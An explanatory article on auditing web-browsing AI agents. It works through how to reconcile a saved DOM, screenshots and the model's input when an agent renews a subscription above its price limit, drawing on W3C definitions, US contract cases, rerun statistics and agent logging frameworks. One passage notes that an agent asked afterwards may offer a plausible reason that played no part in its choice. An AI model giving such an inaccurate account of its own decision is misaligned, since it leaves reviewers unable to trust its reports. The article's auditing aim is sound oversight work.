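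The structured record can also include a line from below the visible part of the page, such as "Price from 1 April: £52". The record shows that the line was on the page, but not that anyone would have scrolled down to it.

### What the agent received

Arguments for the pixels or for the structure go wrong when they become claims about the agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested one group of agents that used both screenshots and the page's HTML. It would be easy to assume that these agents had the link addresses. In fact, each agent received a screenshot and a list giving the number, role and label of every interactive element. An entry for the pop-up might be:

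```
[4] link "Continue"
```

The screenshot doesn't show the link's address, so a reviewer who found a link to a malicious file in the saved DOM could accuse the model of ignoring an obvious warning that it never received.

Both stored records can mislead a reviewer about what the agent saw. If a text-only agent's serializer deleted the sentence with the price, the agent received neither £45 nor £52. In that case, its mistake was renewing without looking for a price, which a reviewer couldn't tell from either record.

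If the developer didn't keep a log of the text the agent received, the reviewer can run the same version of the serializer on the saved DOM. The output is strong indirect evidence of that text, provided the software saved the DOM at the moment it built the agent's input.

A product can be at fault even when its model acted correctly on the input it received. If the software sent the model only the £45 price, the model followed its instruction, but the resident still paid £52. Somebody decided that the agent would read the DOM, when it would read it, and whether it would check the price again before paying. The input log helps separate the model's errors from errors in the surrounding software, and the developer may well be responsible for both.

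### Describing the user

No person looked at the council's page during the renewal. The resident saw the agent's messages, perhaps only "Renewed at £45", and the chat log can show what they were. What a user *would* have seen on the page is a hypothetical question, with no definite answer until the reviewer specifies who is looking and how.

A usable version might be: "A sighted resident with a 1280 × 720 window, 100% zoom and a browser set to English, who looked just before the click and didn't scroll, would have seen £52." If the agent's browser had the same settings, the screenshot is good evidence for this. A different user could get a different answer:

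| Change to the user | What could happen on the council's page |
|---|---|
| Uses a phone | The stylesheet hides the price column to save space |
| Zooms to 200% | The price drops below the window |
| Scrolls down | A note about April's price comes into view |
| Has weaker eyesight | A pale grey £52 is too faint to read |
| Prefers Welsh | The site sends its Welsh page, with an older price |

The effect of browser zoom is easy to calculate:

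space for layout = window size ÷ zoom

At 200%, a 1280 × 720 window fits only 640 × 360 CSS pixels. Even if the layout stayed the same, a price 400 CSS pixels from the top of the page would be inside the window at 100% and outside it at 200%. The layout often changes too, because many sites switch to their phone layout at a width of about 640 CSS pixels.

Readers can interpret identical pixels differently depending on their language. "Renews 04/05/2027" means 4 May to a British reader and April 5 to an American one.

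A screenshot shows the page under only one combination of settings. A reviewer who has the saved DOM, stylesheets, fonts and images can often lay the page out again for a phone, which a screenshot doesn't allow. In that case, the structured record is better evidence of what another sighted user would have seen, although the site may have sent phones different HTML.

### W3C's definition of "visible"

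W3C's *Examples of Visible*, meant for people who write accessibility tests, supplies part of such a description. It defines content as visible if making it fully transparent would change the pixels in any part of the document that is in the viewport or can be scrolled into it. To apply this to the £45, a reviewer would render the page, make the price transparent, render it again and compare the two images.

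| Where "£45" is | Visible under W3C's definition? | What a sighted resident would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| White text on white | No | Select the text |
| #FEFEFE text on white | Yes | Select the text |
| Below the viewport | Yes | Scroll |
| In a closed panel | No | Open the panel |
| In the digit-swapping font | Yes | Nothing, but the price would look like £52 |

The definition has no minimum pixel change, so a difference that nobody could notice still counts. It also depends only on whether text affects the screen, not on what a person would read the text as, so the remapped price passes.

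In one of W3C's examples, a single element supplies both the blue text and the blue background. Making the whole element transparent would remove the background and change the pixels, so the reviewer has to make only the text transparent.

Visibility also depends on the device. W3C lists text positioned 9,999 pixels off the page as not visible, but notes that it might appear on a larger device or a long page. The definition assumes a user who is willing to scroll but doesn't specify their eyesight or window size, so it is still necessary to state which user is meant.

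### Screen-reader users

W3C defines visible content as content "perceivable through sight", which doesn't cover a resident who listens to the page. The accessibility tree is closer to what that resident experiences than the screenshot is. If the amount on the page had an outdated screen-reader label or a remapped font, the resident would hear £45 while the screen displayed £52.

In those cases, "What would a user have seen?" has two correct answers. A reviewer who reported only £52 would be giving what sighted residents would have seen, without saying so. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also chose which users' view to treat as correct when they scored models against the value on screen.

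The tree still doesn't record what the resident would have heard. Screen-reader users often jump between headings or form fields, so they may skip a price in an ordinary paragraph. They can choose how much detail the software announces, and screen readers may vary in how they handle the same entry. An announcement of a price change may be over before anyone captures the tree. The closest evidence would be a log or recording of the speech from a named screen reader, with its settings and the keys the user pressed.

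Some people also combine a screen reader with partial sight or a magnifier. A magnifier enlarges one area of the screen at a time, so a resident could read the "Renew" button without seeing the price. Neither the full screenshot nor the tree is a good record of what that resident would perceive.

### How US courts judge what a page showed

American courts regularly have to describe a typical user in disputes over online terms. A company argues that a customer accepted the terms behind a link by clicking a button. The terms usually include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The customer replies that the notice was too easy to miss.

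Later courts often cite the test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under that test, a customer who didn't actually know of a site's terms is bound by them only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the customer did something that clearly signaled agreement. The notice must be in a size and format that a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen.

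In *Berman*, one customer on a desktop computer and another on a phone each clicked a large green button near two lines of tiny grey type. The court found the type barely legible, and the links in it hard to recognise because they were underlined but not in a different colour. It added that consumers don't have to hover over plain-looking text to discover links.

Those links were in the page's HTML, and an accessibility tree would probably have listed them as plainly as the green button. The court's reasoning therefore favours the screenshot on the question of notice. The other half of the test, whether the user agreed, depends more on wording, which either record could supply. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), one sign-up screen had a notice that customers accepted the terms "by signing up", but its only button was labelled "Continue". The court found this too ambiguous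 to count as agreement, and held that a user must agree to terms and not merely see them.

In both cases the judges worked from images made for the lawsuit, not from a recording of the customer's screen. ClassPass's marketing director said its images were substantially the same as the original pages, and both sides accepted them. The customers in *Berman* disputed the company's recreations, but the court assumed the images were accurate because the company lost either way.

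Judges who agree on what the screen looked like can still disagree about what a reasonable user would have noticed. In *Chabolla*, the majority found no notice sufficient to bind the customer, while the dissenting judge found three that were conspicuous. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026), the majority described a link to a video service's terms as small, dim grey text beneath two large red buttons. The dissenting judge thought the same link stood out against its black background and that a careful user wouldn't have missed it.

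The *Tejon* majority also held that it isn't reasonable to assume users will scroll past a prominent button. It relied partly on *Specht v. Netscape*, a 2002 ruling about licence terms below a download button. According to the extract in Internet Library, the *Specht* court saw no reason to think that people scroll down just because there is more page. W3C's definition would count such text as visible because a user could bring it into view, whereas the courts considered whether a user probably would.

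A single screenshot doesn't show how a page scrolls, which can affect what a user sees. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), a man had used a mortgage-referral site on his phone. The pages scrolled automatically as he filled in the boxes, so the notice of the site's terms was always on the same screen as the button. The court counted this in the company's favour and held him to the terms, though it called the question close. It also relied on the site's records of his clicks.

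The version of the page also matters. *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), from the law firm Proskauer, describes *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania case in which three customers of a finance app had used a 2019 screen that didn't make clear how they would accept the terms. Two of them later clicked "I agree" on a 2025 screen that did. The court put those two customers' claims on hold for arbitration and let the third customer's claims continue in court. Proskauer advises companies to keep timestamped screenshots of each version of a page and logs of what users did.

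These decisions concern whether customers accepted a set of terms, not which of two prices applied, and they rest on the laws of particular states. They are most useful here as examples of how to work out what a user would have seen. In each one, the court had to establish which device the user had, which version of the page it showed and how the user moved through the page before it could decide what a reasonable person would have noticed.

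### What counts as an original

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that wants to prove what a document contained must generally produce an original or an acceptable copy. Rule 1001(d) defines an original of electronically stored information as any printout "or other output readable by sight" that accurately reflects the information. The University of Iowa reproduces the text in *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs*.

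The phrase "readable by sight" covers a printed copy of the DOM as well as a screenshot, so it doesn't favor the pixels. As worded, the rule lets people present stored data in a form they can read, without ranking one form above another.

Whether its accuracy condition is met also depends on what someone is trying to prove. A printout showing £45 is accurate if the issue is which characters the council's page stored, but a screenshot in the digit-swapping font isn't. If the issue is what the stored screenshot contains, a print of it showing £52 is accurate. A court could accept both prints as originals and still have to decide whether either shows what the agent received or what a resident would have seen.

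### When the user never saw the page

In all the cases above, people used the websites themselves. The garden-waste resident sent an agent instead, and the decisions don't settle whether a notice or a price on a page binds someone who does that.

Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325L.14* (2025), which dates from 2000, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. FindLaw gives the same rule for California, whose law the Ninth Circuit applied in *Chabolla*. Under the Minnesota statute, the resident's absence doesn't by itself prevent a contract, but other law determines its terms, including whether it is for £45 or £52.

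National Law Review lists as unresolved whether a site's terms are enforceable when an agent transacts for a user who has never seen them. According to FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent*, a user may authorise an agent weeks before the purchase and never see the checkout page, which makes it harder to pinpoint when the user assented. Evidence of assent may be spread across the original instruction and the user's standing settings.

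The council in the example is British, so US law wouldn't govern the renewal anyway. *Artificial acceptance*, by the UK law firm Cripps, explains that a seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract is formed, though the buyer needn't have read them. Cripps asks whether an AI system's acceptance binds a user who was never shown the terms, and points out that such a system can't be an agent in the legal sense. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says “I Agree,” Who’s Consenting?* starts from a similar position for European law. It argues that the user is bound only if the software acts under an authority that is enforceable against others and the site follows the rules for online contracts, including a chance to review and correct the order.

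A court considering the garden-waste renewal could therefore ask what a reasonable person at the screen would have seen (£52), or what the software that visited the page received (possibly only £45). It could also ask what the resident had authorised. The key evidence would then be the original instruction with its £50 limit, which is in neither the screenshot nor the DOM.

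## Resolving a disagreement step by step

No standards body appears to have published a procedure for settling a conflict like the one in the garden-waste log. The procedure below combines the mechanisms and measurements described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The procedure borrows one rule from research on testing agents, which is to check the evidence before blaming the agent. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built tasks in which a value changes while an agent is working. Before they count a failure against the agent, they check that the change happened as planned and that the model received the intended information. Their logs can show that the server sent a page and that the software delivered it to the model, but not that the model understood it.

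### The seven steps

1. State the question. Whether the agent misread the price depends on the agent input, whether a resident would have stopped depends on the screen, and whether the renewal broke the limit depends on the charge.
2. Retrieve the agent input for this step, including any earlier steps still in the model's history. If it contains only one price, the reviewer knows which price the agent received, whatever the stored records contain.
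3. Put the DOM copy, the screenshot, the request to the model and the click in order of time. If a time is missing, list every order that is still possible.
4. Match the viewport, scroll position and scale, so that a box in the DOM snapshot and a spot in the screenshot refer to the same place.
5. Classify the conflict by what differs between the records.
6. Test the likely causes, starting with the test that needs the least extra data.
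7. Answer the question with a stated confidence, or write "cannot be determined".

For step 4, the reviewer can convert a position in the snapshot into a position in an ordinary viewport screenshot:

position in image = (position in document − scroll offset) × device scale

Suppose the price is 300 CSS pixels from the top of the document, the page is scrolled down by 120, and the device scale is 2. The price should then be (300 − 120) × 2 = 360 pixels from the top of the screenshot. A full-page screenshot needs no correction for scrolling.

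Step 5 narrows down the causes:

| What differs | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| £45 is only in the DOM | Hidden text | Check its layout entry, colours and anything painted over it |
| £52 is only in the pixels | Canvas, image, embedded frame | Find the element whose box covers £52 |
| The DOM has £45 where the screen shows £52 | Remapped font, late price change | Draw "£45" in the saved font; look at a second DOM copy |
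| Both have the same words in a different arrangement | Reordered layout | Compare the boxes of services and prices |

Some tests involve opening the saved page in a browser. Saved pages may not reproduce a site's logins, remote requests, timers or changes of state, according to *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), a study that worked from them. A reviewer can use a saved page to test a font or a layout, but not to find out whether a script changed the price.

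Positions can also drift when a saved page is opened in a later browser. *AllSERP* (2026) opened search-result pages from 2022 and 2023 in a 2026 browser and compared them with the original screenshots. The content had moved by a median of about 13 pixels, and by about 45 at the bottom of the page. The rows in the council's grid are only 40 pixels apart, so a drift of that size could put a price beside the wrong service. Boxes saved at capture avoid this problem.

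In step 7, "established" can mean that a saved record shows the answer directly, and "likely" that the evidence favours one answer without ruling out the others. If the remaining explanations give different answers and the evidence favours none of them, the finding is "cannot be determined". Similarly, in their own scoring, Kadu and colleagues leave an item unresolved when the archive lacks the information, and they don't count a check they couldn't complete as a pass.

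### The subscription example, solved for each cause

Suppose the agent was text-only. Its software extracted the DOM's text, ignoring the page's styles, and sent that text to the model, which chose "Renew".

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | What the agent received | What a sighted resident would have seen at the click | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden old price | £45 has no layout entry; £52 is ordinary text with a box | Both prices, with no sign that the page hid one | £52 | Agent: its software passed on hidden text |
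| Remapped font | "£45" comes out as £52 in the saved font | £45 | £52 | Page |
| Canvas drawing | £45 is fallback text inside a canvas, and the canvas's box covers £52 | £45 | £52 | Page |
| Reordered layout | "Garden waste" shares a row with £52 but comes just before £45 in the DOM | Both prices, with £45 after "Garden waste" | £52 beside "Garden waste" | Page |
| Late price change | A DOM copy made after the screenshot has £52 | £45 | £52 | Recording for the mismatch; agent for using an old price |

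"Agent" here means the model and the software around it. In the hidden-price case, the software is mostly at fault, though a careful model might have noticed the two prices and asked the resident. If the software had sent the accessibility tree instead, the model would have received only the £52 price. Renewing would then have been the model's error, even though the stored DOM contains £45.

The model followed its instruction correctly in the font and canvas cases, and in the reordered layout it had good reason to take £45 as the price of garden waste.

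In the late price change, the records disagree because the software captured them at different moments. The agent also didn't check the price again before it clicked, and that separate fault is why the resident overpaid.

Agents don't reliably make that check. In clinic-booking tasks by Kadu and colleagues, the location of an appointment changed after Claude Opus 5 had seen it. The model booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page included a reminder to check the source, and in 15 when the page showed the new location. In an insurance task, however, the same model looked up the changed policy again without being prompted and succeeded all ten times. Developers can avoid relying on the model to check by reading the price again just before the click and adding it to the model's input.

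For an image-only agent, the answer is the same in all five cases. The agent received an image showing £52, and if the digits were legible at that size, the error is the model's.

### A case that missing data leaves open

Suppose the input log contains £45, and the DOM snapshot has £45 in a normal box exactly where the screenshot shows £52. The log has no font file, no second DOM copy and no capture times. The page has no other 4 or 5 in the same font to compare against.

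Three explanations remain:

| Explanation | Price on the screen at the click |
|---|---|
| The font draws 45 as 52 | £52 |
| The price rose after the DOM copy | £52 |
| The price fell after the screenshot | £45 |

The reviewer can establish that the agent received a price of £45 and so, as far as the agent could tell, kept to its limit. The reviewer can't determine what caused the disagreement or what a resident would have seen at the moment of the click. A receipt for £52 would make the fall in price unlikely, but it wouldn't help choose between the other two explanations. If the council's site uses a digit-swapping font today, the font is the likely cause, but this isn't certain because the council could have added it since.

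### When the agent received both prices

If the agent's input included both the text with £45 and a legible screenshot with £52, the reviewer can't tell from the log which price the agent relied on. To investigate, the reviewer can resend the same input to the model and then change one record at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with their probes.

The reviewer has to start each rerun from exactly the input the model had. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines this input as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the model's tools, and the full message history. The reviewer should record the action the model proposes without carrying it out, because otherwise each rerun could buy another subscription.

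| Input | If the model usually renews | If it usually declines |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with both prices | The renewal was typical for this input | The renewal was unusual, and reruns may not explain it |
| Screenshot only | It misreads £52 or disregards the limit | It can read £52 and apply the limit |
| Text only | It accepts £45 | Something else in the input made it renew |
| Both, with the text changed to £52 | It didn't need the £45 to renew | The £45 led it to renew |

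The last version is the cleanest test because only the price differs from the original. Withholding a whole record changes more. For example, an agent that clicks by reference code can't specify the "Renew" button without the text.

Rerunning the original input provides a control. Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar control in *ReplayRCA* when they test whether replacing a single action would have rescued a failed run. They also replay the agent's own action from the same point and subtract how often the agent then succeeds anyway. If the garden-waste agent renews in 18 of 20 reruns with the original input and in 2 of 20 with the text changed to £52, showing £45 instead of £52 raised the renewal rate by 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points.

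### How many reruns are enough

One rerun of each version isn't enough for most commercial models. Their answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model pick its most probable next token every time. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. But Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly. In that setup, running the same version more than once adds no information.

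Shah reports each rate with a Wilson interval, which suits small numbers of runs. For a renewal rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the garden-waste step, some possible results are:

| Renewals with original input | Renewals with text changed to £52 | 95% intervals | Does this support reliance on the £45? |
|---|---|---|---|
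| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 57–100% and 0–43% | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 38–96% and 4–62% | Not enough runs |
| 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 53–89% and 11–47% | Yes |
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 70–97% and 3–30% | Yes, strongly |

Five runs of each version are therefore enough only if the results are all or nothing, and 20 is a reasonable default. Canale and Soulis use five, but they average over 62 failed runs, while the reviewer has only one step to learn from.

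The rerun may also have to start earlier, at the step where the agent first used the price. Shah points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. If the agent wrote "£45, within the limit" two steps before clicking, that text is in the message history, so changing the price at the click might make no difference.

Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to respond to this input, so it is likely, but not certain, that the model relied on the DOM. The test also has to use the same model. A provider can change the model behind a name, so Zhang and colleagues saved the time of each request to OpenAI and the version fingerprint that came back. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine whether it relied on either record.

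### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it renewed is a poor substitute for the reruns. Its answer would be new text, written from a history that already includes the renewal, and the model could give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. Models are also poor at tracing failures from a transcript. Shah reports that on one collection of failed agent runs, the best accuracy at identifying the step responsible was about 14%.

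Zhang and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they asked models to say whether each answer came from the pixels, the structure or both. GPT-5.4 never claimed to have relied on the pixels alone when its answer had followed the structure. That was one model answering short questions, so it doesn't show that agents can explain a purchase reliably. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the click is more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, mainly because it can suggest which step to rerun.

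### Would it be simpler to trust the pixels?

Always trusting the screenshot would be simpler, and it works well for determining what a sighted resident would have seen. It gives the right answer in all five solved cases. *AllSERP* also favors original screenshots over pages reopened years later.

The rule fails when the question is about the agent. A developer who followed it could conclude that the text-only model had ignored a price above its limit, although in three of the five cases (the font, the canvas and the late change) the model never received £52. The developer might then replace the model and keep the software that caused the problem.

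*WebRISE* (2026), which tests web pages built by AI models, uses each record for the checks it suits best. It uses a log of DOM changes to check short-lived events, such as a loading message, and screenshots from before and after an action to check what the user ends up seeing. An action passes only if every required check passes.

### Limiting the work to actions that matter

Reviewers don't have time to go through seven steps for every click, and most clicks don't need it:

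| Work | When to do it |
|---|---|
| Save the input, the two records and the times | Every step, automatically |
| Compare key values in the two records | Consequential actions and the earlier steps that supplied the values |
| Steps 1 to 3 | Every mismatch in a key value |
| Steps 4 to 7 | Mismatches that could have changed the action |
| Reruns | When the agent received both values and somebody needs to know which one it followed |

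If the conflict had been between £45 and £47, the reviewer could have stopped after step 3, because both amounts are within the limit and the decision would have been the same. Often the reviewer can stop even sooner, after checking the input log. If the log contains only £45, that answers the question about the model, and the reviewer needs to find the cause of the conflict only to get the page or the software fixed.

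We estimated earlier that checking key values on consequential actions would raise about 70 alarms in 10,000 steps. Another seven conflicts that were real would add three and a half hours of work at half an hour each, though both the number of conflicts and the time per conflict are guesses. Running four versions of a rerun 20 times each takes 80 model calls per case, but a script can make them unattended.

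### The least a recorder must save

Recording is harder to cut down on than reviewing, because an ordinary-looking page may turn out to be where the agent got its price. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can fetch a screenshot again later. It recommends logging a hash of each screenshot and linking every click to the observation before it. The recorder should keep the image as well as the hash.

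For each step, the recorder needs to save:

| Data | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full request to the model (image, text and history) and the reply | Showing what the agent received; reruns |
| Model version and settings | Reruns |
| Times of the DOM copy, screenshot, request and action, from one clock | Late changes |
| Original screenshot, capture settings, viewport size, scroll offset and device scale | Showing what was on the screen; matching positions |
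| DOM snapshot with boxes, paint order and selected styles | Hidden text, canvases and reordered layouts |
| Font files | Remapped characters |
| A second DOM copy, made just after the screenshot | Telling a late change from a remapped font |
| The action, any dialog, and a link to the input that led to the action | Connecting the decision to its evidence |

Fonts and message history change little from step to step, so the recorder can store each file once and refer to it by its hash.

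Chrome's snapshot command supplies most of the DOM data. According to Chromium's definition, it also reports whether a checkbox is ticked and which menu option is selected, details that are often wrong in saved HTML. It has no field for the capture time or a screenshot, so the recorder has to add both.

The law doesn't yet fill these gaps. Mahale sets out a similar list for tracing decisions by AI agents in general, and finds that the EU's AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The logging duty for that and other listed high-risk uses doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, and is unlikely to cover a garden-waste renewal. Its minimum storage period of six months would also be too short, because a resident might not notice the higher price until the subscription comes up for renewal a year later.

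### Agent frameworks that already save it

Skyvern, a browser-agent framework, comes closest. Its *Using Artifacts* lists separate files for the screenshot sent to the model, the page text placed in the prompt, and the full request, along with the HTML, a network log, a video and a Playwright trace. Screenshots taken after an action have a different label from those sent to the model, so the reviewer is less likely to confuse the two. Skyvern replaces web addresses with short codes before sending the text and saves the key to those codes. The reviewer can therefore tell that the model received a code and not the real address.

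Skyvern's *Get artifacts for a run* page also lists session replays and archives of individual steps. Neither page lists a file for fonts or computed styles, although the trace or network log might contain some of that data. Each file has a creation time, which may be later than when its contents were captured.

Playwright's traces are a good record of the page. The *Trace viewer* shows the DOM before and after each action and a strip of screenshots. Playwright's tool for AI models can record the same kind of trace with a network log. The model runs outside Playwright, so the developer has to save the model's input separately.

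OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, keeps the screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree in one browser record. A separate function produces the text shown to the agent. If the log lacks that text, a reviewer can rerun the function.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator that can retrieve a single recorded step or its saved DOM. The evaluator identifies evidence by references that are independent of the codes the agent uses for page elements. That helps because "e9" might refer to the "Renew" button at one step and another element at the next.

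A framework's defaults and examples can also make the review harder. Cua's *Chat History* describes a setting that removes older screenshots from the model's input, and its example keeps only the last three. Its sample code for saving a conversation also removes the image data, so a developer who copies that code will have no screenshots to review. A developer who stores every screenshot separately could have a clear image of £52 from five steps before the click, even though the model no longer had that image when it chose to renew.
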